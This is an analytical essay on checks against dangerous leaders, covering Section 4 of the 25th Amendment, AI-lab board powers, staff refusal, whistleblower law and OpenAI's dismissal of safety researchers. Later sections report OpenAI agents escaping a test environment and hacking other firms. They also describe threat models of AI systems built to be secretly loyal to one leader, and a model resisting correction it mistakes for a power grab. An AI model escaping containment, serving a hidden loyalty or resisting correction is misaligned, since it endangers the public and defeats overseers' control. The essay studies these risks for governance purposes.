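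Schlesinger's later conduct also supports the critics. Ford thought Schlesinger had deliberately ignored his orders during two crises in the spring of 1975, the fall of Saigon and the seizure of the American ship *Mayaguez*. Schlesinger may have had his own account. But nobody claimed that Ford was unhinged, and an official who gets into the habit of resisting a dangerous president can easily keep resisting the next one.

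The objection applies most strongly to the secrecy. Officials who fear a president could tell the congressional leaders of both parties what they have asked commanders to do, or at least keep a record for later review. Either would increase the risk of a leak, but the secrets came out anyway. Ford learned from the newspapers in 1974, and a book led senators to question Milley in 2021, eight months after the events. Milley testified that he had immediately told Chris Miller, the acting defense secretary, about Pelosi's call, but he did not say in his opening statement that he had told Miller about the meeting that followed.

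### Costs and successors

Schlesinger stayed in office for 15 months after Nixon left. According to the OSD Historical Office, Ford kept him on to reassure allies that American policy was stable. Ford fired him in November 1975 after a series of disputes, the last over the defence budget, so the events of 1974 were only part of the reason.

In 2023 Trump wrote that the punishment for Milley's China calls would once have been death. President Biden pardoned Milley in January 2025, hours before Trump returned to office, to protect him from politically motivated prosecution. Within days the new defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, revoked Milley's security detail and clearance and ordered an inquiry into his conduct.

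Future chairmen will know about Milley's punishment, and a president who believes that a general once obstructed him has a reason to choose a more obedient successor. Goldsmith doubts that subordinates would now resist even an illegal nuclear order. He may be too pessimistic, because we can't infer from the punishment of one officer for a meeting and some telephone calls what another would do when faced with an actual launch. But someone who wanted to prepare a safeguard in advance, as Milley reportedly did, would have more to lose than he had.

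In April 2026, a claim spread that a successor, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had stopped Trump from using the nuclear codes. Larry Johnson, a retired CIA analyst, made the claim on a podcast and said the confrontation took place during a White House meeting about Iran. IBTimes UK reported that footage mentioned in the podcast did not establish what had happened and that members of Congress were sceptical.

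The chairman has no power to veto a launch. This makes the story less plausible but doesn't disprove it, since Johnson was describing a general who went beyond his role. The White House denial is weak evidence, because officials would have denied the story either way. Caine would also have had strong reasons to keep quiet about a real confrontation, including the secrecy of nuclear procedures and the risk to his job. Without a document or a witness who was in the room, there is no good reason to believe Johnson's claim. Graff found a witness to Schlesinger's supposed order only after 48 years, and that officer would not let him publish his name.

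## How does formal removal of an unfit leader work?

The US Constitution has a procedure for suspending an unfit president, but it works best against one who can't contest it. Under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, the vice president and eight cabinet secretaries can take away a president's powers without waiting for Congress. If he objects, they need two-thirds of both houses to keep him out, which is more votes than Congress needs to impeach and remove him. Nobody has used Section 4 since the states ratified the amendment in 1967.

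### Section 4 step by step

Section 4 is for a president who is "unable to discharge the powers and duties of his office" and can't or won't admit it. Neale (2018), in *Presidential Disability Under the Twenty-Fifth Amendment*, explains the procedure to members of Congress:

1. The vice president and a majority of the 15 department heads declare in writing that the president is unable to do his job. They send the declaration to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore, a senior senator. A majority is eight. Congress may pass a law naming another body to act in the cabinet's place.
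2. The vice president immediately becomes acting president. The president keeps his office but loses its powers.
3. The president can reply at any time that he is able to serve. The vice president and a majority of the secretaries then have four days to repeat their declaration. If they don't, he gets his powers back.
4. If they do, Congress has 21 days to decide, after assembling within 48 hours if it isn't in session. The vice president stays in charge only if two-thirds of those voting in each house find the president unable. If either house falls short, or Congress doesn't vote in time, the president returns.

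The vice president's agreement is essential. Every secretary could sign the declaration, and without him it would have no effect.

The text does not say clearly who is in charge during the four days in step 3. The legal scholar Brian Kalt, quoted by Hot Air (2018), thinks the best reading leaves the vice president in control, but he admits the wording is ambiguous and commentators often read it the other way. If they were right, a president could take back his powers and dismiss the secretaries before they signed again. Acting secretaries would then run those departments, and Neale's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment* (2021) notes that in the 1960s some senators questioned whether acting secretaries could take part. Two people might both claim command, and an officer who received a nuclear order would have to decide whom to obey.

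### The votes needed in a contested case

The table assumes that all 435 representatives and 100 senators vote.

| | Section 4, if the president resists | Impeachment and removal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first? | The vice president and 8 of 15 secretaries | The House |
| Votes needed in the House | 290 | 218 |
| Votes needed in the Senate | 67 | 67 |
| When does the president lose his powers? | At the first declaration | When the Senate convicts him |
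| Can he come back? | Yes, and he can keep trying | Not during that term |

Section 4 therefore takes 72 more votes in the House than impeachment does, as well as nine signatures from the president's administration. Just Security's *Letter to the Editor* argues that if Congress lacks the votes to impeach a president, it surely lacks the votes to sideline him under Section 4. The 34 senators who could block his conviction could also block the use of Section 4, and so could 146 representatives.

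*What the 25th Amendment Is Really For* (Kalt, 2019) describes a situation in which the larger number of votes might be easier to get. Members of the president's party may find it less painful to agree with his own vice president that he is ill than to agree with the opposition that he is a crook. They could also help by not voting, since 35 absences among his supporters in the House would lower the threshold from 290 votes to 267.

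Even after a successful vote, the president can declare himself fit again as often as he likes. Each time, the vice president and a majority of the secretaries have to sign again, and Congress has to vote by the same majorities. If every round took the full 25 days, there could be 14 in a year.

### Is a dangerous president "unable"?

At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, John Dickinson asked what "disability" meant and who would judge it. The National Constitution Center notes that no reply is on record. The 25th Amendment later established who would judge disability but did not define it.

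The drafters were thinking mainly of presidents who could not function. James Garfield lived for 79 days after he was shot in 1881 and signed only one official paper in that time. His vice president, Chester Arthur, stayed away from Washington for most of that period to avoid seeming to seize power. Woodrow Wilson was unable to do his job for months after a stroke, and his vice president would not take over either. Kalt calls this problem "the unmanned helm". Birch Bayh, the senator who led the work on the amendment, told colleagues in 1965 that "unable" meant an impairment of the president's faculties that left him unable to make or communicate decisions about his own competence.

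Richard Poff, one of the amendment's main supporters in the House, described the less obvious case of a president who, because of "mental debility", was unable or unwilling to make any rational decision, including the decision to stand aside. Such a president might be awake, talkative and determined to stay in office.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Twenty-Fifth Amendment and Presidential Inability, Part 7* (2024), the drafters left "inability" undefined so that later officials could deal with unforeseen emergencies. The report quotes a commentator who says the drafters did not mean it to cover incompetence, poor judgment or impeachable conduct. This makes a lucid but reckless president a difficult case. Kalt imagines one who orders a nuclear strike on a whim, and says the trouble is that he is "all too able". He accepts that stretching the term might be morally justified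 to save millions of lives, but only if the attempt worked. He also worries that doing so would make it easier to suspend later presidents who posed much smaller threats.

A Yale law clinic takes a broader view in *How the Twenty-Fifth Amendment Applies Today* (Just Security, 2026). It argues that officials do not need a formal diagnosis and could infer a medical inability from a documented pattern of highly erratic decisions, if they consulted doctors who knew the president's condition. The clinic doubts that one alarming episode would be enough, and it excludes policy disputes altogether. It is less definite about a president committed to a course that would endanger the world and that his own vice president and secretaries strongly oppose. It thinks that in an extreme case, officials could combine a record of openly lawless conduct with medical evidence.

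Kalt's reading fits the drafters' main concern better, although Poff's example gives some support to the clinic's. Neither reading would reliably cover a president with no history of erratic behaviour who became enraged one night and chose the most destructive lawful strike. The courts would probably leave the meaning of "unable" to the officials and legislators who have to vote on it. A president's opponents therefore need to persuade nine officials and, if he resists, up to 357 members of Congress, rather than win the legal argument in general.

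### When officials considered it

Ronald Reagan's advisers discussed Section 4 in March 1981, while surgeons were operating on him after an assassination attempt. His chief of staff and two other aides talked about it at the hospital, as did cabinet members at the White House. They dropped the idea when they heard that he would recover. They could not have acted without Vice President George H. W. Bush, who was on his way back from Texas and confirmed the decision when he arrived. For a few hours the president was unconscious and the country had no acting president, which is the situation the amendment's drafters most wanted to prevent.

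Early in 1987 an aide wrote to Reagan's new chief of staff, Howard Baker, that the president was "inattentive and inept", and urged him to consider Section 4 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment. Baker watched Reagan at a meeting on 2 March, found him alert and dismissed the report. Baker may well have been right, but a chief of staff has no role under Section 4, and he settled the question without a medical examination or a cabinet vote.

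After the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the House voted by 223 to 205 to call on Vice President Mike Pence to use Section 4 of the 25th Amendment against Donald Trump. Pence had already refused, saying the amendment was for "presidential incapacity or disability", which implied that he wanted a medical judgment. Betsy DeVos, the education secretary, is the only department head reported to have supported using Section 4, and she resigned the day after the attack, so she could no longer sign a declaration.

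The House impeached Trump on 13 January by 232 votes to 197, which was enough for impeachment but 54 votes short of two-thirds. In February, after he had left office, the Senate voted 57 to 43 to convict him, ten votes short of the number needed.

Pence might not have needed two-thirds of Congress, however, because Trump's term ended on 20 January. If Pence and eight secretaries had signed a declaration on 8 January and Trump had objected the same day, they would have had until 12 January to repeat it, and Congress would then have had until 2 February to vote. Pence could have governed until the term ended unless either house voted sooner and fell short of two-thirds. The Republicans still controlled the Senate, so they might have forced an early vote. Even then, Pence and eight secretaries could have suspended Trump for several days, but they didn't try.

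### The calls in 2026

Members of Congress also urged the use of Section 4 against Joe Biden because of his age, and against Trump again in 2026. That January, Trump sent Norway's prime minister a message saying he no longer felt obliged "to think exclusively about peace" because he had been denied the Nobel Peace Prize. Three Democrats in Congress responded by calling for the amendment to be used, but Dagens' *The amendment Democrats want used against Trump* reported no support from Vice President JD Vance or anyone in the cabinet.

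The calls for Trump's removal grew louder in April, when he threatened to destroy Iran's civilisation. Some came from the right, including the former Republican representative Marjorie Taylor Greene. The White House called the effort "pathetic". Ya Libnan's *Democrats in Congress are calling for Trump’s removal, using the 25th Amendment* (2026) pointed out that Trump was considering whether to endorse Vance for president in 2028, which gave Vance a strong reason to stay loyal.

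According to reports cited by Just Security, Trump's aides kept him out of live discussions that month while rescuers searched for an airman in Iran. They reportedly gave him updates at intervals because they thought his reactions wouldn't help. If the reports are true, people close to Trump doubted his judgment enough to work around him, but nobody began the formal procedure. Working around a president is easier than suspending him, and he may not find out, but he can still give any order he likes.

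Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Nine days later, *Trump Sparks Calls for the 25th Amendment After Morning Meltdown* (Ornedo, 2026) reported new demands to invoke the amendment after a series of social media posts by Trump. The election will make impeachment easier from January, since the House can impeach by a simple majority, but it makes little difference to Section 4 of the amendment. *Donald Trump and the 25th Amendment* (IBTimes UK, 2026) explains that Democrats still can't compel Vance to act, and that controlling both houses doesn't give them two-thirds of either.

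### A panel of doctors or former officials

Reformers have tried to reduce the cabinet's role by using the clause that lets Congress name another body. In April 2026 Representative Jamie Raskin introduced a bill for a 17-person commission. Its members would include four physicians and four psychiatrists, according to Fox News' *House Dems unveil bill to examine removing Trump using 25th Amendment*. Mediaite's *House Democrats File Bill to Form 25th Amendment Commission* adds that each party would choose four former senior officials, and that the first 16 members would elect a chair. Each party's leaders would pick eight members in all, so neither party's appointees could form a majority of nine alone.

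The commission's members would not owe their jobs to the president, and he could not dismiss them. They could also examine him, which the cabinet has no power to do. Under a similar bill that Raskin introduced in 2017, the panel would have taken a refusal to be examined into account in its findings.

Doctors might still disagree. The political scientist Robert Gilbert, whose work Neale discusses, warns that an ambiguous medical report could badly damage a president and make it harder for the vice president to act. Medical evidence also may not settle whether a president is fit to lead. In April four psychiatrists told congressional leaders that experts had identified narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy in Trump, according to Common Dreams' *'We Are at a Dangerous Precipice'*. These are lasting personality traits, and a president with all three could still make and communicate decisions.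 Medical tests could also fail to identify a president who would order a reckless attack.

A rival bill from 2017 would have given the task to all living former presidents and vice presidents, except any whom Congress had removed. They would have known the job's demands better than any doctor, and the president could not have ended their careers. But when Neale wrote in 2018, six of the ten people who qualified were Democrats, enough for a majority against a Republican president, and that would have given his supporters an easy reason to reject the verdict.

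A panel could also be slower than the cabinet. After Congress voted to activate it, Raskin's 2017 panel would have had 72 hours to examine the president and another 72 to report, while eight secretaries could sign a declaration in an afternoon. Neale says the 2017 panel would have replaced the cabinet in the procedure, but Raskin describes his new panel as acting "alongside the Vice President and the Cabinet". If a panel replaced the cabinet, the people assessing the president would be more independent, but the country would lose its quickest way to suspend a president.

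The Constitution requires the vice president's consent, and none of these bills could change that. The president could also veto any of them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a Congress that could impose a panel on an unwilling president would already have enough votes to win a contested case. The best time to create a panel is probably before anyone has a particular president in mind, though a healthy president has little reason to sign the law.

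### Suspending first and deciding later

The officials who can start the process owe their positions largely to the president, and this was deliberate. Poff recommended the cabinet partly because its members would be "most loyal to him politically", and Kalt regards their reluctance to act as "a feature of Section 4, not a defect". If a president's own allies declare him unfit, voters have less reason to suspect a plot by his opponents.

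The same design makes Section 4 a weak check on an apex insider. A president who fears a declaration can fire the secretaries he suspects. He can't fire the vice president, but a vice president who acts takes over the president's powers and may look like a usurper. Neale cites scholars who think timid vice presidents have been a bigger problem than ambitious ones, and Arthur's behaviour in 1881 supports their view.

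Once nine officials do agree, however, the president loses command immediately under Section 4, whereas an impeached president can go on giving orders until the Senate convicts him. The vice president could then hold power for up to 25 days before Congress had to vote, or 27 if it was not in session. *Letter to the Editor* is sceptical of most proposed uses of Section 4, but it makes an exception for an erratic president who is about to use nuclear weapons, because the procedure "can at least buy the country some time". Kalt's *Section Four of the Twenty-fifth Amendment* (2019) also suggests using it during an impeachment to sideline a president who is arguably unable to discharge his duties.

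The vice president and cabinet secretaries would have to act before the president ordered a nuclear strike to prevent it, since nobody could collect nine signatures in the minute or so it takes to send the launch message. After Trump threatened Iran on 7 April, his vice president and secretaries had several hours in which they could have acted if they had believed him and wanted to stop him.

Suspension also makes a mistake easier to correct, because a president who turns out to be fit gets his powers back within weeks. But the officials who suspended him can expect him to fire them if he returns, so they may wait until they are sure of winning in Congress. Waiting makes the procedure less useful, because it is meant to let them act before the final vote.

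### What a company could borrow

A company board can usually remove a leader much more easily. It can dismiss a chief executive by a simple majority, without showing that he is ill or has done anything wrong, unless the company's rules prevent it, as SpaceX's do. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman this way but could not make the decision last.

Section 4 names the successor in advance and requires his signature before anything happens. If OpenAI's directors had needed Mira Murati's signature on the dismissal, they would have found out beforehand how far she, their choice for interim chief executive, supported it. They might then have had to give up the plan or look for another successor first.

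A laboratory could also write rules for suspending its chief executive. For example, a named deputy could run the company for 25 days, during which the chief executive would have no access to its models and no authority over its staff. The directors would have time to present their evidence, and employees could wait for the result instead of choosing sides over a weekend. Employees could still threaten to leave, and a founder with most of the votes could still replace the board unless the rules protected it during the suspension.

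The company would also have to decide what happens if the 25 days pass without a decision. Under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, the president returns to power, so his allies in Congress can save him by preventing a vote. If the company made removal the default instead, a few directors could turn a temporary suspension into a permanent dismissal by refusing to hold a vote.

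## Can staff still check a leader when AI does their work?

Staff can still check a leader for now, because AI laboratories need people to direct and supervise their AI systems. Staff can refuse to carry out a leader's plan or tell outsiders about it. Both checks weaken as AI takes over more of the work. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 has also made some employees afraid to raise concerns.

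### How a leader could come to need fewer people

A refusal usually succeeds only when many people join it. One engineer who won't do a job is easy to replace, but OpenAI could not have replaced nearly all its staff in 2023. A single person can be enough to disclose a secret, so a leader who has one to keep has a reason to involve as few people as possible.

If each person working on an illegitimate project has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 1,000 people does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. With ten people, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. It would be even lower if the leader picked the ten most loyal employees.

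Forethought describes three routes to a coup, each of which could reduce the number of people whose help a leader needs. The first is singular loyalty, where AI systems openly obey one person or a small group. The second is secret loyalty, where the systems hide whom they serve. The third is exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

Singular loyalty could arise without a plot. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a laboratory trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also want ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The system will carry out legal but unethical orders that the engineers might have refused.

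Secret loyalty is hardest to create the first time, because employees or other AI systems might notice the attempt. After that, the compromised systems can help build their successors and pass the loyalty on. Forethought worries that armies and governments would eventually use systems descended from them.

Automating AI research could lead to exclusive access to powerful models. Researchers currently need these models to do their jobs, so a laboratory has to let many people use them. If AI did the research, the company could withdraw that access and cite security as the reason. A leader could also assign more computing power to a favoured project, which can make the same model perform much better. The score of OpenAI's o1 model on a mathematics test rose from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent when it had more computing power to work through the problems.

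AI workers might greatly outnumber a laboratory's human staff. Forethought expects the largest AI company to have about 10²³ operations per second available by 2030, and cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI is as efficient as a brain, that is enough for 1 million to 10 billion AI workers. The range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but even 1 million is far more people than any laboratory employs.

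Nathan Reeves, the fictional project leader whose robots surround the White House, shows how the three factors could combine. The government gives him broad authority over a national AI project. Once his AI can improve itself, he gradually replaces his researchers with systems that answer only to him. He then starts to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and an AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. When Reeves later gives an order that his researchers would have refused, he has already replaced them with AI.

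The story is invented, and its researchers give up their jobs with little protest. Real researchers could object while the project still depended on them. But they would have to act early, when their leader had done nothing worse than automate some work, as every competitor would be doing too.

### How much of the work AI did in 2026

Anthropic has published the most direct figures on automation at a laboratory. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), it said its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

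Anthropic took these measurements itself, and it used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led. It also sells Claude to programmers, so a high figure is good advertising. The direction of change is more credible than the exact percentages.

Neither figure measures how well Anthropic could run without its staff. Writing code is only part of building a model, and people still supervise the research that Claude leads. Automation may even give some employees more leverage for a while, because a company that has automated most steps depends heavily on whoever does the rest. But a leader can win over or replace 20 essential employees more easily than 2,000.

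Human supervision is also a weaker check if each supervisor oversees more work than anyone could read. An engineer who writes a piece of code knows what it is for, but a supervisor who approves thousands of changes a week might miss one that should be stopped.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The largest collective action by AI staff in 2026 was aimed at the US government, not at their own leaders. On 28 July employees of the main laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

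SiliconANGLE reported in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) that the letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it. A day later, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the total was above 1,200 and included senior executives. OpenAI also endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

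The timing helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

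The letter shows that many employees will sign a public warning, but not that they would oppose their own chief executive. The signers asked the government for tools to use later, and some of their leaders agreed with them. Jasmine Wang, who signed it while working at OpenAI, guessed that the signers made up 8 to 10 per cent of frontier laboratory staff. On that estimate, the laboratories would have kept about nine-tenths of their employees even if every signer had resigned.

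Another letter came closer to a test. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They wanted their leaders to turn down the kind of arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. But signing a request is much safer than refusing to work.

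### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, for mishandling sensitive information (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*). All three worked on AI safety and believe OpenAI dismissed them because of that work.

Balesni and Korbak were known for their work on chain of thought, the notes that many AI models write while they work through a problem. In 2025 they led a paper arguing that companies should keep these notes readable. Anyone supervising a large AI workforce would rely heavily on these notes, and OpenAI's researchers used them to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

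The fullest account of the dispute is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer, the three researchers raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand. Balesni helped write a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, and he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI also authorised him to speak about it to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and that he then shared a version with Greenblatt that contained no company secrets.

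Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak communicated with him partly on the messaging app Signal.

On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

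The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They describe what OpenAI told them as follows:

| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
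| Jasmine Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it |

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking out. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined" in the letter the three researchers published. They praised the researchers' willingness to challenge ideas, but said they would not argue about individual cases in public. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

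OpenAI may have had good grounds. A company has to protect designs that rivals want to copy, and Anthropic also excludes model architectures from the information its employees should share with METR. Disappearing messages make it hard to rule out a leak. But Greenblatt denies being The Information's source, Korbak says such messages are normal security practice in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI has not said publicly what information any of the three mishandled. The evidence is not enough to show either a serious leak or a pretext, and both could be true if OpenAI enforced a real rule more strictly against its critics than against others.

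The dismissals can discourage other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. People who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with such groups, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and was completing contracts with outside assessors.

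Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and another researcher over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later said he was dismissed for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the latest dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. His point holds even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers, since the company investigated them, judged them and kept the evidence to itself.

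None of this shows that Altman wanted them fired. In his post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He didn't mention Altman. But a chief executive who wanted to silence critics could use the same security team and confidentiality rules, and leave the meetings to someone else.

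### What whistleblower law protects

Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that this leaves a gap at AI laboratories, where some of the gravest dangers are legal. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little help.

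California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills the gap. The section published by FindLaw bars a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The danger need not involve breaking a law. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, a risk is catastrophic only if it could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

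Under SB 53, covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is unclear how far this definition reaches. Other employees are protected only when they report violations of SB 53, and the law applies only to people with California employment contracts. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the bill's maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is a trivial sum for a frontier laboratory, though an employee who wins a retaliation case can also recover legal fees.

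The law covers reports about a chief executive. An employee can go to California's attorney general or a federal authority, and the company can't legally punish them for it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer must withhold it from that person, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains. The other directors still receive it, so the board gets information that its chief executive hasn't filtered.

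This exception has limits. A report that describes a dangerous project without accusing the chief executive would still go to the chief executive. The staff who run the channel work for the company, and anonymity offers little protection if only ten people know about the project. The directors who read the report may be unable to act on it if a founder controls the board, as at SpaceX.

A secret loyalty would be hard to report even to the attorney general, because the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that a hidden flaw in a model could cause deaths or losses on the scale the law requires, perhaps years before anyone used the flaw. SB 53's list of protected recipients also leaves out journalists and outside groups such as METR. The three OpenAI researchers deny sharing any secrets, but if one of them had given METR confidential evidence of a danger, this section of the law would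 not have protected the disclosure.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would go further by covering contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and by protecting reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that such protections might win enough votes in the next Congress to override a presidential veto.

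All these laws depend on a human employee seeing something worth reporting. If AI did the work, outsiders would need another way to find out. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes one possibility, a planned revision of the FRONTIER Act that would require disclosure and audits when AI systems build new models with little human involvement.

### Could AI systems refuse instead?

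If AI replaces the people who might have refused, developers could train the AI to refuse as well. Forethought wants them to write this into their model specs, which describe how a company intends its models to behave. AI systems would have to follow the law, and those doing AI research would refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty.

An AI system that refused a leader would have some advantages over a human employee. It would have no salary or shares to lose, and every copy would follow the same rule, so the leader could not look for a more compliant one. The rule could also be somewhat hard to remove, because a leader who wanted the next generation of models to be secretly loyal would need the current generation to build them, and it would refuse. For this to work, a laboratory would have to train the rule into its models while people still did enough of the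 work to check it.

A good rule may be hard to write, however. Forethought points out that an AI system often has less information about the situation than a person would and is easier to fool, since a leader could feed it false news or split a plot into harmless-looking tasks. A rule against illegal acts would not cover a leader who accumulated power lawfully, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities might disagree about what was legal. A broader rule would block legitimate work for governments and armies.

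Refusal is also risky because developers need to be able to correct a model that behaves badly, and the model might mistake a correction for a power grab and resist it. A rule that the model may decline to help but may not interfere with anyone else would reduce this risk, but the model would then do nothing to stop a leader who found other help.

The company, which answers to the chief executive, writes the instruction and can change it. For now, changing it would still require engineers, some of whom might object or tell the board. But a leader might not need to change it. For internal research, laboratories already keep versions of their models with few safeguards, and OpenAI has said that it trains some of its research models not to refuse even unsafe requests. A chief executive with private access to such a version could ignore the published rules for the other models.

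Forethought has more confidence in safeguards that one person can't cancel, such as government oversight and terms of service that a technical system enforces. A laboratory could apply the same principle by requiring the board and an outside auditor to approve any change to its model spec's rule on seizing power, and by letting nobody use an unrestricted model alone. The auditor would need access to the models and their training data to confirm that the laboratory had trained the models to follow the rule.

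## How much evidence justifies acting before the harm?

How much evidence an overseer needs depends on what it plans to do. A modest suspicion can justify an inquiry, which does little damage if the leader is innocent, but a dismissal needs much stronger evidence. OpenAI's directors had good reason to investigate Sam Altman in November 2023 and the legal right to dismiss him. But they dismissed him without a full inquiry and gave the public no way to judge whether they were right.

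### Too late or too soon

An overseer who waits for clear proof that a leader is misusing power may get it only when it is too late to intervene. For example, if a chief executive secretly had a model trained to be loyal to them, the first unmistakable sign might be the model acting on that loyalty.

Acting on suspicion is also dangerous, because it takes power from someone who may have done nothing wrong and often gives it to the accusers or someone they choose. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, testified that the board heard reports that he and Greg Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Her account is second-hand, but employees could easily have believed the accusation, since four directors had removed the chief executive in secret and picked his replacement.

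### A simple rule for acting on suspicion

The evidence threshold is how probable a feared harm must be to justify acting against a leader. One way to set it is to compare the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that the suspicion is right, H the harm that acting would avert if it is right, and C the harm that acting would do if it is wrong. The expected harm is *p* × H from doing nothing and (1 − *p*) × C from acting, so acting is better when *p* is greater than C ÷ (C + H).

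Suppose a board suspects that Daniel, its chief executive, is about to release a model with a dangerous flaw. Dismissing him would prevent $900 million of damage if the suspicion is right, but cost the company $100 million if it is wrong. The board should therefore dismiss him if the probability that it is right exceeds 100 ÷ (100 + 900), or 10 per cent, even if the suspicion is probably false. Criminal courts require a much higher probability because they treat a wrongful conviction as much worse than a wrongful acquittal. If it were 19 times as bad, the threshold would be 95 per cent.

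H includes only the harm that acting would prevent. If Daniel's dismissal has a one-in-ten chance of lasting, H falls to $90 million on average and the threshold rises to 100 ÷ 190, or about 53 per cent. Under this rule, challenging a leader therefore takes more evidence the more securely he holds power, even though a secure leader may be the most dangerous kind.

### Why the rule misleads

The arithmetic stops being useful when the feared harm is enormous. If a colleague warns that Daniel might use AI to seize the government, and the board values that harm at $100 trillion, the threshold probability falls to about one in a million. Nobody can tell whether the chance that Daniel is plotting a coup is one in a million or one in a billion. The board could therefore use the rule to dismiss almost anyone who might run a frontier laboratory.

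Accepting this result as insurance against a very unlikely catastrophe overlooks that removing Daniel would pass the danger to his successor, who would control the same models. A colleague could suspect the successor on equally thin grounds. H should therefore be only the difference between the harm expected from Daniel and the harm expected from his successor. C should include the effect on later warnings, which people will stop believing after a few false alarms.

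Another problem is that the accuser usually estimates both the probability and the harm. A deputy who wants Daniel's job has an obvious reason to exaggerate both, and an honest colleague who has spent months collecting evidence against him may do so without noticing.

Ronan Farrow, who investigated Altman with Andrew Marantz for the New Yorker, found that rivals were promoting damaging claims about Altman's private life. Many people in the industry had repeated such claims to him as common knowledge. Farrow said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he looked into one of the most persistent claims and found no evidence for it.

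Leaders can use the same reasoning against their overseers. Marantz thinks the heads of competing AI companies believe the stakes are so high that "anything is worth doing to win that competition". A chief executive who believed this could decide that deceiving the board was justified to keep AI out of a rival's hands.

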